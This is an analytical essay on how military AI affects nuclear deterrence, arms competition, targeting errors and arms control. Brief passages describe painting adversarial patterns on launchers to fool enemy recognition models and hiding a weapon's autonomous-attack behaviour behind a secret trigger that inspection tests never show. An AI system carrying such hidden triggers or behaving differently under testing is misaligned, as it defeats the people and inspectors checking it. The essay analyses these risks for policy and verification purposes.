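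Radar satellites avoid these gaps, but covering a large country takes many of them. A 2007 study for the US Congress implied that 88 large radar satellites, at roughly $1 billion each, could watch a given area 75 per cent of the time. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small ones for $5–10 million, but each surveys only about a hundredth as much ground, so matching one large satellite would still cost $0.5–1 billion. Inflation since 2007 makes the saving somewhat larger than these figures show. Matching all 88 would take nearly 9,000 small satellites. That number is no longer far-fetched, since SpaceX had more than 5,800 working Starlink satellites in April 2024.

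Software then has to pick out the launchers from ordinary lorries, among which they are as rare as in the earlier example of false alarms. The other side can make this harder. In the 1980s Soviet engineers worked on a missile and launcher that looked from outside like a common articulated lorry, of which there were hundreds of thousands on Soviet roads. If an image shows no difference between the two, more training won't help software tell them apart. Fetter and Sankaran add that a state could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy radio transmitters for every real one.

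A state hiding its launchers can also try to fool the enemy's image-recognition software. Researchers have shown that small changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it, and that the same changes often fool other networks. The state could therefore train a substitute model, find a pattern that fools it and paint that pattern on its launchers without seeing the enemy's program. Researchers defeated 13 defences against such attacks in a 2020 paper, but nobody has found an attack that always works.

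A state searching for an enemy's nuclear forces can't easily test for the enemy's deceptions, because a sensible enemy saves the best ones for war. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi missiles broke up as they fell and confused the American Patriot defence system, which needed eleven software changes before it worked against them. A state attempting a disarming nuclear strike would have no time to make such changes once the strike began.

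Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, reached a similar conclusion about a proposed American radar system. Simple countermeasures could interrupt its tracking, but the missiles were not certain to survive. Lieber and Press would reply that an attacker also has drones, ground sensors and intercepted signals, and that hiding from all of them is much harder than hiding from one satellite.

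### Hitting the truck before it moves

After ten minutes, a launcher driving at 60 kilometres per hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of its starting point, which on open ground is an area of about 310 square kilometres. After two minutes, the area is only about 13 square kilometres.

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), a RAND study, reports a model of attacks on a retaliatory force's launchers. For missiles with a ten-minute flight, covering one launcher took three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton ones, so an attack on 100 launchers would need 300 or 500 warheads. One or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from close by could cover each launcher. Conventional weapons became practical only with flight times of a few minutes.

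The last result matters because a threat to use conventional weapons is easier to believe than a threat to start a nuclear war. But an attacker would have to move those weapons close to the launchers, which is difficult in the interior of Russia or China and would probably alarm the defender. AI could help more by letting the weapon search for the launcher as it arrives than by improving image recognition, which does not shorten the missile's flight. Geist and Lohn thought such a search would require extremely sophisticated guidance.

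Conventional weapons have already hit nuclear forces that are easier to find than mobile missiles. According to SIPRI, Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and early-warning radar. A bomber parked at a known airfield is a much simpler target than a disguised lorry in a forest, so these raids provide little evidence about whether mobile missiles are vulnerable.

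### One hundred launchers

If a state has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one, ten survive on average. At 99 per cent, one survives on average, and the attacker has a 37 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of destroying all 100, if the outcomes are independent. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each launcher.

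The outcomes are unlikely to be independent, because the same software looks for every launcher. The last two rows of the table assume a 10 per cent chance that the defender has a decoy that draws the attack away from half the launchers.

| Attack | Launchers surviving on average | Chance that none survives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt each at 90% | 10 | 1 in 38,000 |
| One attempt each at 99% | 1 | 37% |
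| Two attempts each at 99% | 0.01 | 99% |
| One attempt each at 99%, possible decoy | About 6 | 33% |
| Two attempts each at 99%, possible decoy | About 5 | 89% |

If the misses are independent, a second weapon almost guarantees success, but it doesn't help against the decoy because the same software sends it to the same wrong place. However many weapons the attacker adds, there is still a 1 in 10 chance that about 50 launchers survive.

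A shared failure doesn't always reduce the chance that an attack destroys every launcher. If one fault caused every miss, an attack on 100 launchers might have a 99 per cent chance of destroying all of them and a 1 per cent chance of destroying none. On average, one launcher would survive. A minister who hears only that average can't tell how likely the attack is to destroy them all.

The size of the arsenal matters as much as the quality of the software. Against ten launchers and no decoys, an attacker with the same 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher would destroy them all about 90 per cent of the time. This supports SIPRI's judgement that large and varied arsenals will probably stay fairly secure, while smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. Lieber and Press also expect the gap between strong and weak nuclear states to widen,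 but accept that a state can still protect its forces if it deploys them well.

They disagree more with Glaser's *The end of MAD?* (2025) about how well the United States could do against a major rival. MAD is mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Glaser introduces journal articles on mobile missiles, submarines, command systems and missile defence, and concludes that American prospects for limiting the damage from a nuclear war are "poor and declining". Fetter and Sankaran wrote one of those articles, so the two works are not independent evidence. Fetter and Sankaran's account of countermeasures is still a good reason to doubt a probability near 99 per cent against Russia or China.

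### Submarines and the transparent ocean

Some forecasters expect AI to expose submarines as well. Asia Times reports a prediction that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s. It also cites Chinese articles claiming that a detection system could cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5 per cent. Two analysts at RUSI, a London think tank, point out in the same report that such detection would require several connected layers of sensors and presumably a lot of data on how the target submarines sound.

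Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI as ways to detect submarines. Only the use of AI to process passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's own noise, improved detection. Sanchez calls this advance evolutionary and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

Better listening may not be enough to find submarines. If a submarine patrols 5 million square kilometres of ocean and a sensor can hear it from 10 kilometres away, full coverage takes about 16,000 sensors. Software that doubled the range would cut this to about 4,000, which is still a huge network to build and protect in wartime. Satellites are a poor substitute. Fetter and Sankaran explain that a fast, shallow submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which radar might detect if the operator already knew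 where to look. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable waves.

### Acting on a mistaken fear

There are fairly strong technical reasons to think a disarming strike would fail, but governments act on what they believe. Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system can be destabilising even if it doesn't work, as long as rivals think it does. If an attack would destroy 50 of a country's 100 launchers but its leaders expect to lose 99, they will plan for having one launcher left.

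History offers some support for this. Late in the Cold War, Soviet leaders feared a strike that would kill them before they could respond. They reportedly considered a system that would launch missiles automatically, but chose Perimetr, which would instead pass launch authority to officers in the field. More recently, according to Geist and Lohn, Russian worries about the safety of mobile missiles seem to have encouraged investment in the Sarmat, a large silo-based missile. The Sarmat is unlikely to survive a first strike without active defences, so Russia would be under pressure to launch it before an incoming attack landed. SIPRI thinks similar concerns about American conventional weapons are probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up.

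A government that sends its launchers into the forest as a precaution makes them safer within hours. But Fetter and Sankaran warn that a rival who detects the preparations may see a last chance to destroy the launchers in their garages. Better surveillance would shorten the time between the first sign of movement and the rival's decision whether to attack.

A leader who fears being disarmed still has reasons not to fire first, though. Launching would make certain the retaliation that he only feared, and he can usually disperse his forces, add decoys or build more missiles instead. According to the Belfer Center brief, the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea, and no war followed. This is weak evidence if Moscow didn't know how closely the Americans were following.

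Beliefs can also be calming, since a state that trusts its decoys can stop worrying about its enemy's software, whether or not the decoys would work. The worst combination is probably one in which both defender and attacker think the software works. The Air Force program that was right a quarter of the time but reported 90 per cent confidence shows how an attacker could come to think so.

### Software with no nuclear role

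SIPRI's paper of June 2025 argues that AI can raise nuclear risk without being connected to nuclear weapons. Its concerns include the threat to hidden launchers and the use of decision-support systems, which may describe a situation, predict what comes next or recommend an action. Even a purely descriptive system can push its user towards acting. For example, a map that shows moving launchers in red and stationary ones in grey draws attention to the moving ones as a danger. An officer who can't see how the software reached a conclusion has little basis for doubting it. Promises to keep people in charge of nuclear launches don't solve this, because the software influences their judgement before they decide whether to launch.

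Faster decisions are most dangerous where leaders already have little time to decide. The United States and Russia keep missiles ready to launch within minutes, and can launch on warning, before enemy warheads land. China and India usually store warheads separately from launchers in peacetime, and France has no launch-on-warning policy. Losing five minutes hardly matters to a government that needs a day to prepare its weapons, but it matters a great deal to a president who has only ten minutes to decide.

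In the United States, Russia and France, one leader can order a nuclear strike, while China may require a collective decision. A collective decision gives more people a chance to object, but it protects less against error if they have all read the same AI summary.

SIPRI's paper describes ways this could happen but no case in which it has. The 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan does not seem to have been one. The paper also cites the eight-country game by Rivera's team as finding that language models often chose more escalatory options than human participants, but the game had none, so this piece of evidence is weaker than it looks.

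### Radars and satellites with two jobs

A conventional campaign could threaten nuclear forces by accident, because many systems serve both nuclear and conventional missions. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and conventional missiles. Russia's Iskander launcher fires short-range missiles that can carry either kind of warhead, so software that correctly identifies an Iskander by its shape still cannot determine which kind the launcher is carrying.

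AI makes this problem worse mainly by increasing the number of strikes. If 1 in 200 military targets also served an enemy's nuclear forces, a campaign of 50 strikes a day would hit one about every four days. At 1,000 strikes a day, the pace of the first day in Iran, it would hit about five daily. The enemy might see five attacks on its nuclear command on the first day and conclude that a disarming strike had begun. Targeting software could put such sites on a no-strike list, as it does with hospitals, but governments keep many nuclear command posts secret, so the list would be incomplete.

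In their commentary *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, Nazir and Imtiaz (2026) apply this to South Asia. They take the Indian claim of 94 per cent accuracy to mean that one strike in 17 may be wrong, and warn that a single wrong strike on a dual-capable system could have irreversible consequences. The figure was for predicting enemy units' locations, not for strikes, but their warning doesn't depend on it, because missile systems in the region can have similar signatures.

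Satellites are likely targets early in a war between major powers. Fetter and Sankaran report that Russian and Chinese analysts have written about disrupting American satellites, and that these attacks might extend to satellites with both conventional and nuclear roles. Large networks of small satellites, which make launchers easier to find, could also make command systems harder to destroy. With 30,000 in orbit, about two dozen would be high above the horizon at any point on Earth, so losing a few would not cut off a country's nuclear forces or give its leaders much reason to panic.

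### The false alarm of September 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported with its highest level of confidence that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty near Moscow, judged it a false alarm and reported a malfunction. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missiles. Nazir and Imtiaz write that a retaliatory strike would have been almost certain if Petrov had passed on the warning, but nobody can know that, because his superiors would still have had to decide whether to launch.

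Geist and Lohn suggest that AI could make such warnings more reliable. A classifier trained on many examples of sunlit cloud might well have rejected the 1983 signal. How much this would help depends on how likely an attack was before the warning. The table is based on a hypothetical system that detects every real attack and gives a false alarm once in 10,000 days, or about once in 27 years. The assumed chance of a real attack is one in a million on an ordinary day and one in a thousand on a day of severe crisis.

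| Warning system | Chance an alarm is real, ordinary day | Chance an alarm is real, severe crisis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original system | 1% | 91% |
| AI with a tenth of the false alarms | 9% | 99% |
| Two original systems that must agree, with independent errors | 99% | Over 99.9% |

On an ordinary day, a second sensor that fails for different reasons does much more to avoid false alarms than software that is ten times better. Sunlight on clouds can fool a satellite camera but not a ground radar, although the radar detects missiles later. AI could be most useful for quickly comparing the readings from both.

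As with targeting software, officers may check less carefully once errors become rare, which would cancel some of the gain. Nazir and Imtiaz point out that Petrov could overrule the system because he knew how the satellites worked and how they might fail. An official who sees "94 per cent probability" from a model that nobody can explain has much less basis for judging whether it is wrong.

Developers also have no record of a real nuclear attack to train the software on, so they would have to rely on tests and simulations. An enemy could look for a pattern of launches that the software classifies as harmless, and might be more willing to strike first if it believed it had found one. Such a pattern would be easier to find if the system were tuned only to avoid false alarms.

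Nazir and Imtiaz favour a design rule called "default-to-delay", under which an unusual signal slows the process instead of speeding up the alert. This suits a country with submarines safely at sea, but a country whose only missiles are in known silos would find the rule much harder to accept, because it could lose the means to retaliate while it waited.

### Whether AI moves the nuclear threshold

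Kunertova applies her argument about damage and casualties to nuclear weapons and concludes that using AI in an attack does not by itself make nuclear retaliation more or less likely. Her study also considered whether a state might explode a nuclear weapon to stop AI-enabled forces, such as a drone swarm, with its electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that disables electronics. Workshop participants thought such a detonation would be highly escalatory, and politically unacceptable for NATO to carry out over its own territory.

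The participants predicted NATO's behaviour, not Russia's, and a drone swarm over the Baltic is a different problem from a threat to hidden missiles. Kunertova's conclusion is still plausible, because a government that has lost a radar station cares more about the radar than about the software that found it. She also accepts that AI's speed and opacity leave more room for error and misperception. Her view is therefore close to that of SIPRI, which is concerned that AI affects which targets an attacker can reach and how long the other side has to think.

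Russia's conduct has so far fit her view. In 2024 it revised its nuclear doctrine to list drones among the aerospace attacks that could lead to nuclear use. Ukrainian drones have since struck its bomber bases, and Russia has not responded with nuclear weapons. But Russia still had its submarines and mobile missiles, so the raids did not threaten its ability to retaliate. A state with a few dozen weapons at a handful of sites might react very differently to the same raid.

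## Competition among the major powers and attempts to limit it

A government with a few dozen nuclear weapons has to guess how well its rival's software could find them, and has good reason to guess high. If it builds more missiles to protect itself, the rival may see a threat and build more too, leaving neither safer. Political scientists call this the security dilemma.

### Why software makes the dilemma worse

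Robert Jervis argued in a 1978 article that the security dilemma is most severe when attacking is easier than defending and when states can't tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. A line of bunkers is plainly defensive, but a program that finds mobile missile launchers could warn its owner of an attack or guide a first strike, and it runs on the same computers in both cases.

Outsiders also can't see how good the software is. Satellite images can show how many tanks are in a depot, but not how often a recognition model raises false alarms. Even the Maven team had trouble measuring its own model's false alarms. Cautious planners therefore prepare for the highest capability their rival might have. Suppose two states each start with 100 units of some capability and take turns building up to their highest estimate of what the other has. If each estimate is 5 per cent too high, the level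 reaches about 122 units after four turns. If each is 50 per cent too high, it reaches about 506. Budgets would stop a real build-up sooner, but both states would still be under pressure to expand.

Software can also change overnight, whereas a destroyer takes years to build, which gives a rival time to respond. A single update could let 5,000 drones choose their own targets instead of waiting for a pilot's confirmation, and the drones would look the same on the airfield. Capability can disappear just as quickly, as it did when Maven's models moved from Afghanistan to the Philippines, but no rival would count on such a loss.

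The dilemma is much weaker for some uses than for others. Hardly any government will feel threatened if a neighbour uses software to predict gearbox failures.

### Whether "arms race" is the right term

An arms race is a rapid build-up in which each side arms mainly because the other does. The United States is certainly moving quickly in 2026. The Pentagon's AI strategy, published in January, treats military AI as a race and requires the department to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of public release. Its seven flagship projects include AI agents for battle management, better combat simulations and experiments with drone swarms. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with technology companies to run their AI on classified networks.

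In June President Trump signed a memorandum that told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Hegseth then announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). The command is still a plan. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that officials had just received deadlines for working out the details.

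Thirty days leaves little time for testing. To be 95 per cent confident that a model makes a particular dangerous mistake less than once in 1,000 cases, testers need about 3,000 trials in a row without that mistake. At 100 trials a day, that takes 30 days. Automated tests can run much faster than that, but exercises with soldiers and aircraft can't.

China's armed forces are preparing for what they call "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI supports everything from command to supply. *Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 Georgetown University study of procurement records, estimated that the Chinese military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, for uses such as intelligence analysis, predictive maintenance and target recognition. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026. The two figures cover different years and categories, so comparing them doesn't show how far ahead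 either country is. China displayed large uncrewed submarines and new drones at a parade in September 2025, but the display didn't show how well their software works.

Russia set up an AI department in its defence ministry in 2022. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that a Russian strike drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets on its own.

It is less clear that these states are arming because of one another. That explanation fits the United States and China fairly well, since American officials often cite China to justify speed and Chinese military writers study American programmes closely. Russia's most urgent reason for putting AI in drones is Ukrainian jamming, which would exist whatever the United States did. Much of the underlying technology also comes from companies that compete for civilian customers.

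Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, rejected the term "arms race" in a 2021 article, partly because military AI took up so little of defence budgets. Spending has grown since, though $13.4 billion was still little more than 1 per cent of the American request. Scharre's main worry was that fear of falling behind would lead armed forces to cut testing short, and the 30-day target makes that worry more pressing. Washington and Beijing are competing more to adopt AI than to accumulate weapons, and the most immediate danger is that either side will use software that doesn't work.

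### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The January strategy also required officials to write "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. Anthropic, whose model Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, refused to let the Pentagon use its products for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. After months of failed negotiations, Hegseth designated the company a national security supply chain risk under two laws, a step that Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) calls unprecedented.

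Courts have split over the US government's two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with the company. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

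Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider …*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse judged a rehearing likely (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

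The Pentagon has not waited for the outcome. In September, officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Korean news site iNews24, citing the BBC, reported on 6 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, about two months later than planned because so many systems contained it. OpenAI, Google and xAI have taken over much of the work.

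Each side has a reasonable concern. Anthropic says AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and Maven's record partly supports this. The Pentagon does not want a supplier to have a veto over a lawful operation, and the appeals court worried about a model shutting down during one. A contract could address the second concern by fixing the permitted uses in advance and barring the supplier from changing the model without notice, but it would not settle who decides what those uses are.

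The dispute also shows that a supplier acting alone can do little to limit military use of AI. Anthropic's two restrictions did not cover decision support, so Claude could sort and analyse intelligence for Maven. The restrictions also lost their effect once the Pentagon switched to other suppliers. OpenAI said in February that its agreement barred its models from directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon could weaken that clause by rewriting its policy.

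### The danger of falling behind

Supporters of rapid adoption argue that restraint would make war more likely. Deterrence depends on a rival expecting an attack to fail. Suppose a state would gain 100 by seizing an island but lose 150 if the attempt failed. It can expect to gain from attacking only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. At 50 per cent it can expect to lose 25, so it is deterred. If better targeting software raises its chance to 65 per cent, it can expect to gain 12.5. The defender can restore deterrence by acquiring similar software.

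This argument is partly sound, and it matters most to states with a stronger neighbour. But it assumes that matching a rival's software cancels the rival's advantage. If the software mainly helps whoever strikes first, then once both sides have it, each has a 65 per cent chance of winning if it attacks and a 35 per cent chance if it waits. Acquiring the software closes the gap between them but gives both a reason to strike first.

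The deterrence argument is therefore strongest for software that helps a force survive and keep fighting, such as programs for air defence, maintenance and supply. It is weaker for software that finds and destroys the other side's forces before they can move. It also does not justify fielding systems before they work. The Air Force's experimental program was right a quarter of the time, and a commander who relies on such a program may not deter a rival who learns how often it is wrong.

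### Directive 3000.09

The best-known national rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The 2023 version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What counts as "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the circumstances. The directive also requires rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic testing, but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

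Senior officials must review a weapon before development and again before use, unless it is exempt, as are some human-supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles. After the 2023 revision, Breaking Defense cited an earlier Pentagon statement implying that no weapon had yet needed the review. The deputy secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver within 30 days and give the reason, the system and how long the waiver will last, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

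These rules may soon change, if they haven't already. Trump's June memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would manage the risks if the new version sped up fielding, cut back testing or limited human judgement.

### What the rules cover

International efforts to limit military AI are mostly voluntary. The 2023 Political Declaration, an American initiative that more than 50 states have endorsed, asks governments to test military AI throughout its life, train users to recognise automation bias and make sure they can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Neither China nor Russia has endorsed it. REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI, began in The Hague in 2023, but support for it has since weakened. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the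 85 countries present signed the final document, and the United States and China did not.

The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/239 in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. It affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked states for their views on uses other than autonomous weapons. Separate resolutions deal with autonomous weapons, and another, from 2025, addresses AI in nuclear command and control. These resolutions do not bind states. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

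| Measure | Legal force | Target recognition | Battle management | Training | Logistics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | Binding within the Pentagon | Only in weapons | Only in weapons | No | No |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Voluntary | General principles | General principles | General principles | General principles |
| REAIM summits, 2023–2026 | Voluntary | General principles | General principles | General principles | General principles |
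| UN Resolution 79/239 | Not binding | General principles | General principles | General principles | General principles |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | No rules agreed | Only in weapons | Only in weapons | No | No |
| US–Chinese statement, 2024 | Political statement | No | Nuclear use only | No | No |

The detailed measures are about weapons, and those that cover all four functions give little detail on any of them. Directive 3000.09 expressly excludes systems that are not weapons, so it would not have required a senior review of the software behind the Minab target list. No measure in the table requires officers to record how long they spent checking a recommendation, or staffs to disclose the assumptions behind 10,000 simulated campaigns. The gap matters least in logistics because logistics errors seldom kill civilians directly.

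The law of war applies to every strike, including those planned with the help of software. It requires feasible precautions but doesn't specify when satellite images are too old to rely on.

According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the US Senate's version of the annual defence bill would bar the armed forces from using AI to decide on nuclear use, or to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The second rule would cover battle management software as well as weapons. But the bill doesn't define that judgement, so a 20-second look at a screen might satisfy the rule.

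### How a treaty mandate became a promise to "elaborate"

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and makes decisions by consensus. Its review conference in November 2026 was supposed to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, counted 98 states in favour of one halfway through the conference week (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a treaty within a year, while a proposal with more support allowed until 2028.

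*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the final night. It appeared in a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that favours a treaty. By Thursday evening, opponents had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". Supporters made repeated concessions during Friday night. At about two in the morning, the draft still called on states to negotiate an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions, but no longer specified that it would be binding. Russia also objected to the remaining call to negotiate such an instrument, and that wording was removed by half past three.

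The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" while admitting that others might see the glass as half empty. The less hopeful view is easier to defend, because the decision does not commit any state to a treaty and any state can still block one in 2028.

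Accounts differ on which country was most responsible for the failure of the Geneva talks. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), relaying The Guardian, stresses Russian objections, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also names the United States. Løvold says both countries weakened the text earlier in the week, but only Russia held out at the end.

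Supporters could now write a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. That would avoid the veto, but the states with the most advanced weapons would probably stay out. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both earlier treaties. A new treaty might still discourage its members from buying or hosting the weapons.

### Why some states refuse binding rules

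Russia argues that existing humanitarian law is enough. The United States has also long preferred voluntary standards, partly on the grounds that better targeting could protect civilians. A drone attack on a hospital is illegal with or without a new treaty, but states have added specific rules to the general law before. In 1995, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned lasers designed to blind people, before such weapons had become common.

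Another objection is that nobody has agreed on what an autonomous weapon is. A broad definition could outlaw missile defences that ships have used for decades, and a narrow one could ban almost nothing. China has taken advantage of this by supporting a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, when one of its criteria for them is that they cannot be switched off once started, a feature few armies would want. Negotiators could avoid part of the problem by regulating particular uses, such as by banning autonomous attacks on people while allowing defence against missiles.

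India has called a binding treaty premature, and countries that are late to develop military AI may reasonably fear that rules written now would lock in other countries' lead. That fear is a better reason to share safety methods and include late developers in the negotiations than to have no rules.

The hardest objection to answer is that states could cheat. A state that follows the rules could lose to one that secretly breaks them, and there are many ways to hide a violation in software.

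### What an inspector could check

Under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases and checked the number of missiles against the declared totals. Inspectors of military AI could similarly count drones, launchers and data centres, but they could not tell from the count which drones choose their own targets.

An inspector who opened a drone and found no radio would have reason to be suspicious, since nobody could send the drone an instruction in flight. Finding a camera and a processor would prove little, because a drone also needs both to steer round trees. Counting advanced chips is more useful for large language models, which need data centres, than for drone software, which runs on modest chips.

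Next, the inspector could ask for the code and the weights, the millions of numbers that a network learned in training. Running the model on test images might show what it can recognise, but not what happens after recognition. A program can use the same weights to draw a box on an officer's screen or to trigger an attack, and the difference may be a single line of code that makes the program wait for a person to press a button. Even if the inspector finds that line, the owner can delete it after the inspection.

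A hash, or digital fingerprint, would help inspectors check whether a drone is running an approved program. It is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different string. An inspector could record the approved program's hash and later compare it with the hash of the program on any chosen drone. This works only if the drone is available for inspection and its computer accurately reports what it is running, and it provides no assurance once the drone has left for the front.

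Testing a weapon's behaviour has limits too. If a weapon attacks without confirmation in one of every 1,000 situations, an inspector who runs 300 tests has a 74 per cent chance of missing the problem. A state that wanted to cheat could hide the behaviour more reliably by making it depend on a secret signal that never appears in a test.

Giving inspectors this access would also be dangerous for an honest state. A rival that obtained the weights of its recognition model could use them to search for a paint pattern that hides a tank from the model. Armed forces will therefore resist the inspections that would reveal the most. Even those inspections would show what a system can do but not how soldiers use it, because the weights do not record whether an officer spent two minutes or two seconds on a recommendation.

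### Measures that work without inspection

Confidence-building measures, such as notifications, hotlines and shared rules of conduct, are less demanding steps that lower the risk of states misreading each other. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for ships and aircraft that met at sea, without limiting how many either country could have. Michael Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021. Such an agreement might, for example, require uncrewed boats to stay two kilometres away from crewed ships. The other side could check this with radar, without seeing any code.

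A rule that boats must keep their distance works even if a state lies about its software, because other states can see whether a boat complies. The rule can't stop a deliberate attack, but it makes accidents less likely and gives commanders a clearer sign that something is wrong.

Incident notices can help a state that has been fired on judge whether the shot was an accident. In the earlier example of two patrol fleets with good safety checks, the victim had to assume a 50 per cent chance that the shot was deliberate. If governments report 90 per cent of real accidents within an hour, and falsely claim an accident after 30 per cent of deliberate attacks, a notice lowers that chance to 25 per cent. If no notice arrives, the chance rises to about 88 per cent. A government that promises notices and then fails to send one after a real accident therefore makes its position worse, so the promise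 is useful only to a state that can detect its own malfunctions quickly.

Audit logs could make such notices more believable. A navy could record each sensor reading, software recommendation and human command, and send a hash of the day's log to a neutral country every evening while keeping the log secret. After an incident, the navy could release the relevant pages, and the hash would prove that nobody had altered them since that evening. It wouldn't prove that the entries were true, but inventing a consistent false record in a few hours is much harder than doing so over several months.

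Logs are also the measure best suited to decision support, because radar can't detect its use as it can a boat. A government could use them to see whether its officers check recommendations, without revealing anything to a rival. It could then publish its rules for reviewing targets, or announce that it won't disperse its nuclear forces because of an AI warning alone. Rivals couldn't verify whether officers followed the review rules, though they could see whether its missile launchers left their garages.

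Hotlines have already proved useful, and they don't require either side to understand the other's software. Indian and Pakistani military operations chiefs used theirs to arrange the ceasefire of 10 May 2025. But hotlines work only if both sides are willing to talk. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.
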